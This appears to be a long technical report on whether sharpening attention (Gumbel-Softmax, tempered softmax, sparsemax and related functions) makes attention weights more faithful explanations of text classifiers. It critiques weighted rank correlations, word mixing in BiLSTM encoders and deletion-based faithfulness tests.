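The results are also not broken down by encoder. The MLP models would be the best place to look for a benefit from noise, because their encoder can't copy information to every position. They also had the most room to improve among the additive and deep models.

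The largest gap is the lack of comparisons that would separate the noise from the temperature. Wen and colleagues tried only one temperature, 0.8, and no tempered softmax without noise. A more informative experiment would train four versions of each model:

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Ordinary softmax (tested) | Tempered softmax (not tested) |
| Gumbel noise | Gumbel-Softmax (not tested) | Gumbel-Softmax (tested) |

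If the tempered softmax gave the same improvement, the noise would be unnecessary, and users could have heat maps that don't change from pass to pass. Gumbel-Softmax at τ = 1 seems more likely to give the same improvement, because a network with additive or deep attention can undo a fixed temperature by rescaling its scores. In that case, lowering the temperature would be unnecessary.

Wen and colleagues don't report whether the noise stayed on during measurement. If it did, the partly random ranks should have made the pools more alike and the order of mutual information harder to detect. A higher correlation would then be more impressive than one measured without noise.

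### A later test of sharper attention

The swap appears to have no published replication. The closest later experiment is in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), which studies networks that coordinate groups of agents, with each agent using attention to weigh information from others. It compares ordinary training with training that also minimises the entropy of the attention weights, which directly rewards peaked attention.

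The study tested three ways of explaining which agents influenced one another. AttentionExplainer uses the attention weights, while GNNExplainer and GraphMask are separate explanation methods. After ordinary training, GNNExplainer gave the most faithful explanations. With the entropy penalty, AttentionExplainer improved and gave the most faithful explanations of any combination of training and explanation method. GNNExplainer improved only slightly or not at all, so the penalty did not make the networks easier to explain in general.

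The experiment supports the idea that sharper attention can explain a model better, and it measures faithfulness instead of mutual information. It also suggests that this benefit doesn't require Gumbel noise. The main reason for caution in applying the result to multi-agent networks is that their agents attend to other agents, not to a long text in which most words are irrelevant.

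## Whether the rank correlation measures better explanation

Gumbel-Softmax maintained or raised the correlation between attention weights and mutual information in 85 of the 99 models that Wen and colleagues tested. But the correlation counts each pair of ranks according to the attention weights, so more peaked weights can raise it without changing how the hidden states are ranked. A higher correlation is therefore not enough to show that the weights explain the models better.

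### Temperature never changes the order

In the film example, lowering the temperature of an ordinary softmax from 1 to 0.8 changes the weights from 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61 to 0.06, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.69. The entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.90 nats, but "dull" still comes first and "plot" second. A lemma in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives the rate at which entropy H changes with temperature when the scores are fixed:

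dH/dτ = Var(s) / τ³

Here Var(s) is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. A variance is never negative, so a lower temperature always makes the weights more peaked unless all the scores are equal. Veličković and colleagues use the same result to justify their adaptive temperature.

The same is true of noisy scores. As Maddison and colleagues point out, the softmax preserves their order at every temperature.

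Suppose we divide a trained softmax model's scores by 0.8, without adding noise or retraining. Every position keeps its rank, so each rank has the same pool of hidden states and the same clusters as before. The mutual information estimates may shift slightly, because the model's outputs depend on the attention weights, but the attention layer still ranks the same hidden states in the same order.

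Any change in the order therefore comes from the noise or from retraining. Noise swaps positions at random, so it can blur a ranking but can't identify more informative hidden states. Retraining could improve the ranking, since training with noise favors wide gaps between useful and useless positions. It is unclear whether the correlation can distinguish such an improvement from sharpening alone.

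### Peaked weights can raise the correlation on their own

For their coefficient, Wen and colleagues cite Shieh (1998), in *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic*. Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, write out Shieh's formula, in which every pair of ranks can have its own weight. To avoid having to choose so many weights, Shieh proposed giving each rank a weight v and multiplying the two weights in a pair:

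K = Σ vᵢvⱼcᵢⱼ / Σ vᵢvⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of ranks, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the two rankings agree on the pair and −1 if they disagree. Wen and colleagues used the mean attention weight at each rank as v.

Suppose there are four ranks, and their mutual information, from the top rank down, is in the order 4, 1, 2, 3, where 4 is the most. The ranking by attention and the ranking by mutual information agree on the three pairs that include the top rank and disagree on the other three, so the ordinary Kendall coefficient is 0.

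If the weights are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the products for the agreeing pairs add up to 0.202 and those for the disagreeing pairs to 0.172. The coefficient is (0.202 − 0.172)/0.374, or 0.08. If the weights are instead 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the sums are 0.210 and 0.0275, and the coefficient rises to 0.77 even though the order is the same.

The effect reverses when the top rank is not the most informative:

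| Mutual information at ranks 1 to 4 | Unweighted | Nearly even weights | Peaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.77 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sharpening moves the coefficient towards the agreement among pairs that include the top rank. In the extreme case, the coefficient is close to 1 whenever the top rank has the most information, however badly the weights order the other ranks. If the four ranks were ordered at random, the peaked weights would give a coefficient above 0.76 in six of the 24 possible orders, compared with only one for the nearly even weights.

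Adding the two weights in a pair instead of multiplying them has a similar but weaker effect. The coefficients for the order 4, 1, 2, 3 are then 0.04 and 0.60. Wen and colleagues cite Shieh, which suggests that they multiplied, but the weighted Kendall function in the Python library SciPy adds the weights by default.

A temperature of 0.8 has a much smaller effect than the gap between these two sets of weights. Without noise or retraining, it turns weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.44, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.08. For the same order of mutual information, the coefficient rises from 0.37 to 0.45. A rise of this size would be enough to move a model into the group that improved.

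Noise could have a larger effect if it stayed on during measurement. In a very long text where every position has the same score, the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution described earlier gives averages of about 0.34, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 for the four largest weights in a draw at τ = 0.8. With these weights, the order 4, 1, 2, 3 gives a coefficient of about 0.72, although the layer has no preference among the positions.

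Whether sharpening raises or lowers the correlation in the 99 models depends on how often the top rank had the most mutual information, which Wen and colleagues don't report. The average correlation with an ordinary softmax was already about 0.66, so the top rank probably had the most mutual information in many of the models. Sharpening would raise any coefficient below 1 in those models and would tend to lower the coefficient in the others, which may explain some of the 14 falls.

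The same arithmetic may produce some of the pattern that led to the experiment, which was that models with lower correlations had more even weights. Two models whose weights order the hidden states equally well can have coefficients of 0.08 and 0.77 just because one has more even weights.

### Sharpening can shorten the list

The number of ranks compared, k, depends partly on how many weights exceed the cutoff of 0.00001, which in turn depends on how peaked the weights are.

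Without noise, a temperature of 0.8 raises the ratio between any two weights to the power 1.25. A position that had one ten-thousandth of the top weight then has one hundred-thousandth, which puts it below the cutoff. A position now falls below the cutoff when its score is about 9.2 below that of a dominant top position, instead of about 11.5.

This is most likely to matter for the hospital notes. If the weights were equal, each token in an average anaemia note of 2,188 tokens would get 0.00046, only 46 times the cutoff. Each token in a 19-token film review sentence would get 0.053, over 5,000 times the cutoff, so text length probably determined k for the film reviews.

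Dropping the lowest ranks can change the coefficient even if the model stays the same. For the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the unweighted coefficient is 0 with all four ranks, 0.33 with the first three and 1 with the first two. With the peaked weights, dropping the fourth rank raises it from 0.77 to 0.84. If the coefficient multiplies the weights, as Shieh's does, ranks near the cutoff have almost no influence. The shorter list would matter more for an unweighted coefficient, or for one that adds the weights, because the sum of a tiny weight and a large one is still large.

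### A perfect correlation can coexist with many wrong heat maps

Even without these problems, a correlation would summarize a whole dataset and could reveal little about a single prediction, as a simple case shows.

Suppose every review has two hidden states, one that determines the model's output and one that doesn't affect it. The model outputs "positive" half the time. The attention layer gives the larger weight to the relevant state in 60% of the reviews and to the irrelevant one in 40%.

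The pool for the top rank then contains 60% decisive states, and its mutual information with the output is 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42 nats. The pool for the second rank has 0.28 nats. The ranks are in the correct order, so the correlation is 1, whether weighted or not. Yet the heat map highlights the wrong position in 40% of the reviews, and the correlation would still be 1 if it did so in 49%.

A test of individual predictions can catch such errors. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) went through the words of each text in order of attention and measured how many words, and how much of the total attention, it took to reach the word that most influenced the prediction. On MPQA, a collection of texts annotated for opinions, it took about 17 words and 0.69 of the attention, which was worse than going through the words at random. But people found the model's trained attention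 sensible 93.3% of the time.

The word count depends only on the order of the attention weights, so changing the temperature of a trained model would not change it. The total attention on the counted words also depends on how peaked the weights are.

### When it makes sense to emphasise the top rank

Many people who look at a heat map notice only the darkest word. If the heat map is meant to show that this word mattered most, putting the wrong word first is a serious mistake, but swapping the 30th and 31st words is irrelevant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that people can read the same importance scores as a prediction of how the output would change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few important inputs. The right test depends on which of these the explanation is for.

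Noise in the low ranks is also a reason to give the top ranks more weight. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, compared several ways of ranking the roughly four million pages of the English Wikipedia. Ranking by the number of incoming links and by PageRank, an early Google measure of importance, gave nearly the same top pages, but the Kendall coefficient between the two rankings was only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. The low ranks were mostly noise, which lowered the overall coefficient despite the agreement at the top. Attention over a long text could have the same problem, with hundreds of words that hardly matter.

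An unweighted coefficient can also stay high despite a large error at the top of the ranking. In *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, Lombardo (2025) moved the last of 1,382 ranked films to first place. The ordinary Kendall coefficient between the old and new rankings was 99.7%, while a version weighted heavily toward the top ranks was 26.6%.

Some weighted coefficients don't average zero for unrelated rankings. In Lombardo's test, the same weighted version gave −52.6% for a random ordering of the films. This happens when the weights depend on both rankings. Wen and colleagues took their weights from the attention ranking alone, so their coefficient should still average zero if the order of mutual information is random.

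So it is reasonable for Wen and colleagues to emphasise the top ranks, but their emphasis changes with the intervention they are testing. Vigna and Lombardo use weights fixed by rank, such as 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. With these weights in Shieh's formula, the order 4, 1, 2, 3 gives 0.49 for both the nearly even and the peaked model. Errors at the top still count more in such a coefficient, but sharpening alone can't change its value.

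### Faithfulness scores with a similar flaw

A related problem has turned up in tests of explanations for large language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, blanks out the rest, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. A good explanation should preserve the output because it keeps the words that matter, but an explanation with high scores everywhere also preserves it, because it keeps more words.

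On film reviews, random importance scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, where higher is better. Attention weights kept 17 words and got 0.052. Established gradient methods kept about 20 words and got just under 0.09, so they also did worse than the random scores.

Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all of an explanation's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeated the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%. On the same film reviews, random scores now came last with both language models they tested, and attention came first with one and second with the other.

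Raising scores to a power preserves their order, and changing the temperature raises attention weights to a power before rescaling them to sum to one. Huang and Chan in effect gave each method its own temperature to remove differences in scale before comparing them. In both their test and the rank correlation, a transformation that preserves the ranking can change the result, although their test favored large scores and the correlation is sensitive to uneven ones.

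### Measurements that would settle the question

The simplest check is to report an unweighted correlation next to the weighted one, and preferably a third with a fixed weight for each rank. All three should use the same number of ranks before and after the swap. Wen and colleagues could calculate these from the weights and mutual information they already had.

A tempered softmax would show how much of the rise comes from sharpening. One version needs no retraining, because researchers could divide the attention scores of each trained softmax model by 0.8 and recalculate the correlation. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) also adjusted attention temperature after training, to study bias in language models. Because the ranking can't change, any rise in the weighted correlation would come from the formula or from small shifts in the outputs. If the correlation rose in about as many models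 as with Gumbel-Softmax, the count of 85 would be no evidence of better explanations. Researchers could then compare any remaining improvement with that of the retrained tempered softmax proposed earlier.

Deletion tests would examine individual predictions, and Shanklin and colleagues describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. The measures can disagree about which explanation is more faithful, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several and reporting where they conflict. A more direct test of the attention layer is to set a position's weight to zero and rescale the rest, as Serrano and Smith did.

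However, deletion tests can also favour a model for being more selective. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up four inputs. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. These contributions are the true explanation of each model. Comprehensiveness, the average fall in the output as the inputs are deleted from most to least important, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies mainly on one input.

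The same thing could happen when comparing a softmax model with a retrained Gumbel-Softmax model, if training with noise has made the Gumbel-Softmax model rely on fewer words. Edin and colleagues solve this by finding the best and worst scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for each model and text, and reporting where the actual score falls between them. Both of their example models then get a perfect result. Trying every ordering is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words, but a search that keeps only the most promising orderings gives a good approximation for longer texts.

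The result can also depend on what replaces a deleted word. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects how explanation methods rank in deletion tests, so every model in the comparison should use the same replacement, and ideally the comparison should be repeated with others. Peakedness is worth reporting as a separate number. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, reports it using the Gini index, a measure of inequality, separately from its evaluation of faithfulness.

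## From hidden states back to input words

Wen and colleagues measured how attention weights correlate with hidden states, but a heat map shades words. If we read a large weight at position 7 as a sign that word 7 mattered, we assume that the hidden state there mainly contains information about word 7. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this assumption. It is often wrong for a BiLSTM encoder, and sharper attention doesn't fix that.

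### How one word reaches many positions

In the film example, the output depends on θ·c = Σᵢ aᵢ(θ·hᵢ). If xⱼ is the vector for word j, the rate at which this total changes with xⱼ is

Σᵢ aᵢ θ·(∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ) + Σᵢ (θ·hᵢ)(∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ)

The left-hand sum is the evidence word j contributes through all the hidden states, and the right-hand sum is the word's effect on the attention weights. An MLP encoder processes each word separately, so only hⱼ depends on xⱼ and the left-hand sum has a single term, which contains the weight aⱼ. In a BiLSTM, every term can contribute, so a word can change the output even if its own position has a weight of zero.

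Suppose, for simplicity, that each hidden state for "the plot was dull" takes 40% of its content from its own word and 20% from each of the other three. With the original attention weights of 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61, the four words make up 0.22, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.32 of the weighted sum. If all the attention moves to "dull", their shares become 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. This lowers the entropy of the attention weights from 1.05 nats to zero, but lowers the entropy of the words' shares only from 1.37 to 1.33 nats.

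Real mixing is less even than this and can also put the peak on the wrong word. Half of a BiLSTM reads from right to left and reaches "the" last, so the hidden state there can summarize the whole review. A large weight on "the" might then mean that the model is relying on "dull".

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why training does little to prevent this. Training on a classification task doesn't reward the network for keeping each word recognisable in its own hidden state, and the network is likely to filter out whatever the task doesn't need. An LSTM also tends to lose information about its input, because the gates that let information through are rarely fully open.

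### Functions that sharpen attention without noise

Most of the evidence on whether sharper attention points to the right words comes from functions that involve no random numbers. Unlike the softmax, they can give a position a weight of exactly zero. The best known is sparsemax, which finds the weights closest to the scores:

sparsemax(s) = argminₐ Σᵢ (aᵢ − sᵢ)²

where a ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. In practice, this means subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, subtracting 0.25 leaves weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

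Sparsemax belongs to a family of functions, α-entmax, that also includes the softmax:

aᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − t)^(1/(α−1))

The number t makes the weights sum to one. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 the weights approach those of softmax. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, used both sparsemax and α = 1.5.

Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, added a setting λ that controls how many weights are zero. Their function, sparsegen, minimises

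Σᵢ (aᵢ − sᵢ)² − λ Σᵢ aᵢ²

When λ is positive, the extra term rewards a large sum of squared weights, one of the measures of peakedness used earlier. Laha and colleagues showed that in the simplest form, the result equals sparsemax(s/(1 − λ)). So 1 − λ acts as a temperature, and λ = 0.2 gives a temperature of 0.8.

| | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
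| Tempered softmax, τ = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A trained model with any of these functions gives the same weights every time it processes the same text. None of the functions can give a lower-scoring position more weight than a higher-scoring one, although they can give several positions the same weight of zero.

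### Measuring the mixture

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention identifies a small set of influential words. They trained BiLSTM and transformer classifiers with softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen attention on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups.

They began by using gradients to estimate how strongly each word in the text affected each hidden state. For each state, they then calculated the entropy of these influences as a fraction of the maximum. A value of 1 means that all words affect the hidden state equally, and 0 means that only one word does.

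| | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

These values indicate a lot of mixing. An entropy of 0.71 in a 179-word review corresponds to about 40 words having equal influence. In a 19-word sentence, 0.93 corresponds to about 15 words. Even the lowest value, 0.46, corresponds to about nine words in a newsgroup post of average length.

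Meister and colleagues then compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance, once for the words and once for the hidden states. The full results in their appendix give these average Kendall coefficients:

| | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax: words | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, softmax: hidden states | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax: words | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
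| BiLSTM, sparsemax: hidden states | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax: words | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, softmax: hidden states | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax: words | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, sparsemax: hidden states | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The softmax results for the BiLSTM are the best evidence of the gap between hidden states and words. The attention weights rank the hidden states fairly well but the words poorly. This fits the difference between the high BiLSTM correlations that Wen and colleagues found and the low ones that Jain and Wallace found.

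The gap is smaller for the transformer and depends on the measure. When Meister and colleagues deleted items instead of using gradients, the softmax transformer's coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.16 for hidden states and between 0.05 and 0.33 for words. So for that model and measure, attention tracked the hidden states no better than the words.

### Zeros distort the correlation

With sparsemax, the BiLSTM's attention seems to become an almost perfect guide to its hidden states on all three datasets, but the attention's correlation with word importance rises clearly only on SST. Much of this contrast comes from how the correlation is calculated. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties. It divides the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs by √(UV), where U is the number of pairs not tied in one ranking and V is the number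 not tied in the other.

Consider a 179-word review in which 13 positions have non-zero weights, which is the average that Treviso and Martins found for sparsemax on their own set of IMDb reviews. There are 15,931 pairs of positions, and in 13,695 of them both weights are zero. That leaves 2,236 untied pairs. The words' importance scores have hardly any ties, so even if the 13 words are the most important in the review and in exactly the right order, the coefficient is

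2,236 / √(2,236 × 15,931) = 0.37

With hidden states, the zeros have the opposite effect. A hidden state with a weight of zero adds nothing to the weighted sum, so its importance is normally zero as well. The two rankings then have the same ties, and every pair with one zero and one non-zero weight counts as agreement. The coefficient is at least 0.93 even if the attention layer ranks the 13 positions in reverse order.

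On IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as Meister and colleagues increased λ. They called this surprising and suggested that sparsity might make attention less faithful. But a higher λ produces more zeros, which lower the highest value the correlation coefficient can reach. At least part of the fall could therefore occur even if the model's attention still picks out the most important words.

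A fairer test would count how many of the top 13 words by attention are also among the top 13 by importance, and do the same for the softmax model. That count doesn't depend on the order of the remaining 166 words.

### A contradiction in the entropy results

Meister and colleagues also tested whether sparser attention makes a model depend on fewer words. They calculated the entropy of the words' importance for the final output, which is low if only a few words matter, and correlated it with λ. All six correlations were negative, ranging from −0.409 for the transformer on 20 Newsgroups to −0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDb.

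They concluded that entropy increases as attention becomes sparser. But by their definition, a larger λ encourages more sparsity, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls as attention becomes sparser, and that the models with sparser attention depended on fewer words. The version in the conference proceedings has the same correlations and conclusion. The appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction, since it reports no results for different values of λ.

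The confusion may have come from the paper that introduced sparsegen. In one passage, Laha and colleagues associate values of λ near 1 with equal weights and very negative values with a single non-zero weight. Their formula implies the reverse, because when λ is near 1 it divides the scores by a number close to zero, which makes the gaps between them very large. A later passage states the relationship correctly.

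If Meister and colleagues had simply reversed λ in their experiments, their conclusion about entropy would be correct. But they plotted the correlation between attention and word importance against the same λ, so the reported fall in that correlation would become a rise. At least one of these findings against sparse attention must therefore be wrong, unless λ had different meanings in the two tests. The conclusion about entropy is more likely to be wrong, because they give the range of λ as minus infinity to 1, which fits the original definition.

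λ also doesn't directly measure how sparse the attention was. A BiLSTM with additive attention can undo a change in λ by rescaling its scores, just as it can undo a fixed temperature. Correlating entropy with the number of non-zero weights would have avoided both problems.

The entropy of word importance was high in all the models, whether it rose or fell with λ, so sparse attention didn't concentrate importance on a few words in any of them. We can rely on that result and on the evidence of mixing, but not on the claim that sparser attention spreads word importance more widely.

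### Does sparsity spread information across hidden states?

Meister and colleagues suggest that when attention is sparse, the encoder may spread information across different hidden states. A plausible reason is that this preserves accuracy. If evidence from 40 words helps the model classify a review, but the attention layer uses only 13 positions, the encoder can carry evidence from the other words to those 13. Each weight would then reflect more words than before.

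They based the idea partly on an experiment with rival models, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. When they started from a trained BiLSTM's parameters and pushed its attention away from the original weights, accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model from scratch to have different attention, accuracy stayed at 0.90, probably because the new model had put the information at other positions. This shows that an encoder can move information to suit the attention layer, but not that sparsity causes it to do so.

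Their measurements of mixing provide little support for the hypothesis. If sparsity made the encoder mix more words into each hidden state, the entropy in the first of the two tables above should be higher with sparsemax than with softmax. It is lower in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small amounts. But the averages combine attended and unattended positions, so they could hide more mixing at the attended ones, and the hypothesis remains untested.

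### Recovering a decision from a few words

Treviso and Martins obtained more favourable results for sparse attention by asking a different question, namely whether someone who sees only the highlighted words can guess what the model decided. Their experiment has three participants:

- The classifier is the model to be explained, a BiLSTM with additive attention.
- The explainer picks a few words from the text, for example those with the largest attention weights.
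- The "layperson" is a simple linear model that sees only those words, without their order, and learns to predict the classifier's decision.

The success rate is the percentage of test texts for which the layperson's prediction matches the classifier's, even when the classifier is wrong. The table shows success rates on film reviews, news, Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, and SNLI. For SNLI, the layperson also saw the whole second sentence.

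| | Words picked | Random words | Gradients | Softmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| IMDB | 10 | 67.3 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| AG News | 10 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Yelp | 10 | 58.3 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |
| SNLI | 4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 82.9 |

Sparsemax had a higher success rate than softmax on four of the five datasets, although the difference was large only on SNLI. It also needed fewer words on SST. When the explainer picked exactly the words with non-zero weights, it picked 2.6 per sentence on average and the success rate was still 85.2%.

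Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. The softmax and sparsemax columns come from different classifiers, so part of the difference may exist because the sparsemax model's decisions are easier to guess. Softmax attention and gradients explain the same model, so that comparison is sound, and attention did better on every dataset.

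They repeated the test with people instead of the linear model as the layperson, using 200 texts each from IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB, people guessed the decision about 89% of the time with five words from either softmax or sparsemax attention, and 73.5% of the time with words chosen by gradients. On SNLI, with four words, they guessed it 72% of the time with softmax and 68% with sparsemax. Sparsemax therefore lost the advantage it had on SNLI with the linear model when people saw the same number of words.

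Treviso and Martins treat the success rate as a measure of how plausible an explanation is. A high rate doesn't make the explanation faithful, because words can reveal a decision without having caused it. For example, they trained one explainer, a separate network, together with the linear layperson. On SNLI, this explainer picked fewer than three words on average. From those words, the linear model recovered 93.5% of decisions, while people recovered only 58%. The two models had apparently learned to use words as signals that meant little to a human reader.

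They also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, since a position with zero weight contributes nothing to the weighted sum. This is true of the hidden state at that position, but the word there can still influence the output through its neighbours' hidden states.

### Why both findings can be true

The simplified film example is consistent with both studies. When all the attention is on "dull", a reader who sees only that word will correctly guess that the model predicted a negative review. But "dull" makes up only 40% of the weighted sum, and the attention weights don't show that the other three words make up the rest.

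In longer texts, ten words such as "dull", "waste" and "boring" may be enough to recover nearly every decision, even though dozens of others also affect the model's output. The layperson needs the highlighted words to be typical of the predicted class. For Meister and colleagues' correlation, the weights must rank all the words by influence, which is much harder, and impossible when many weights are zero. Sparse attention can therefore select a good short summary of the evidence while still being a poor measure of how much each word contributed.

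### Agreement with human annotation

Changing the training objective can also sharpen attention. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) added the entropy of the attention weights to the classification loss, so that training penalised spread-out weights. They compared this with two other additions to the loss, one that rewarded agreement with words that human annotators had highlighted and one that used a simple rule to favour nouns, verbs and adjectives.

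They used BiLSTM models and three datasets with human highlights: e-SNLI, which adds highlights to SNLI; HateXPlain, a set of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal; and Yelp-Hat, a set of restaurant reviews. They measured plausibility as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words with the most attention are those that annotators highlighted.

The entropy penalty improved plausibility only marginally. Nguyen and colleagues first describe a consistent improvement on all three datasets but later write that there was none on Yelp-Hat, so the benefit there is doubtful. The result was very sensitive to the size of the penalty. At a setting of 0.06 on e-SNLI, the F1 score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one example, the first sentence describes two children lying on a rug with a square of wooden bricks between them, and the second states only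 that two children are on a rug. The attention highlighted just "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second. The weights were very peaked, but highlighting "with" doesn't help explain the prediction.

Encoder depth mattered more than any of the three additions. With every method, using three or five BiLSTM layers instead of one improved classification but made the attention agree less with the annotators. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper encoders suppress the information that distinguishes words. This agrees with the evidence of mixing and led them to doubt that attention in deep transformers would be plausible.

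Their experiments didn't test whether the attention was faithful. Training can push weights towards the words people would choose while the BiLSTM brings in the decisive evidence from other words. An annotator may also highlight words the model doesn't need. On e-SNLI, rewarding agreement with annotators reduced classification performance, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the annotators' instructions. For example, the annotators did not highlight words that appeared in both sentences, even though such words can be important evidence that one sentence implies the other.

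### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If mixing in the encoder causes the gap, changing the encoder may help more than changing the attention function. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to keep each hidden state hₜ close to the vector eₜ of its own word. The simplest were to attach eₜ to the hidden state or add it. Another was to penalise the distance between them by adding

(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

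to the loss, where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They also gave the encoder a second task, in which it had to predict 15% of the words after they had been masked or changed, so that the hidden states had to retain information about individual words.

Tutek and Šnajder concluded that these changes make it more credible to interpret a recurrent model through its attention. They viewed a model more favourably if changing its attention weights changed its decision, because fewer alternative explanations then remain. However, their definition of a faithful explanation relies on a person's judgement of which words are relevant to the task, so it is closer to the meaning of "plausible" in this report.

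Attaching eₜ to a hidden state leaves the state's information about other words in place. The distance penalty removes that information, but a very strong penalty would make the BiLSTM process each word alone and lose the benefit of context.

The orthogonal LSTM in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* makes hidden states less alike by removing each new state's component along the average of the earlier ones. This makes it more informative to know which position received the attention, but it doesn't establish which word was responsible, because two very different hidden states can each contain information from the whole sentence.

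### What carries over to Gumbel-Softmax

Sparsemax, entmax, sparsegen and the entropy penalty all sharpen attention without noise, so experiments with them can't show what noise does. But the encoder mixes information from different words before the attention layer computes its weights, so the mixing also affects Gumbel-Softmax attention. Even when a Gumbel-Softmax draw is rounded to select a single hidden state, that state can depend on every word in the text. The improvement that Wen and colleagues found in most of their models therefore doesn't establish that the highlighted words mattered more.

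Noise may push the encoder to spread information even more than sparsity does, since a BiLSTM can reduce the harm from noise by copying evidence to several positions. A sparsemax layer selects the same positions every time it processes a given text, so these copies aren't needed. No one appears to have tested whether noise has this effect. One could test it with the entropy measure that Meister and colleagues applied to hidden states, preferably averaging positions with large weights separately from those with small weights.

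The favourable results of Treviso and Martins only partly apply to Gumbel-Softmax attention. Temperature doesn't affect the order of the weights, so lowering it in a trained model can't change which ten words their layperson receives, and any benefit would have to come from training. If the Gumbel noise stays on, the explainer may also pick different words each time for the same review.

Wen and colleagues' MLP models don't mix words, so a better ranking of hidden states is also a better ranking of words. For encoders that mix words, selecting the words before encoding is a more thorough remedy than sharpening, because a discarded word then can't affect the output through its neighbours.

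## Random gates that keep or drop words and graph edges

Sharper attention can't show which words mattered if the encoder has already mixed them. A Gumbel gate avoids this problem by acting on the input itself, randomly keeping or dropping one word of a text or one connection in a graph before the network makes its prediction. Some of the best evidence that Gumbel noise can improve explanations comes from gates on graphs. Research on word gates has also found several ways that selection can fail.

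### How a gate differs from an attention weight

A gate is a Gumbel-Softmax with two options, keep and drop. If a network keeps a word with probability p, the word's score is s = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the value of the gate is

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + L)/τ))

where L is the difference between two Gumbel numbers. The network multiplies the word's vector by z. At any temperature, z is above 0.5 with probability p. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) uses one such gate for each input feature to explain classifiers.

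Unlike attention weights, gates don't have to add up to one. In "the plot was dull", a network could keep "plot" and "dull" with a probability of 0.95 each, or drop all four words.

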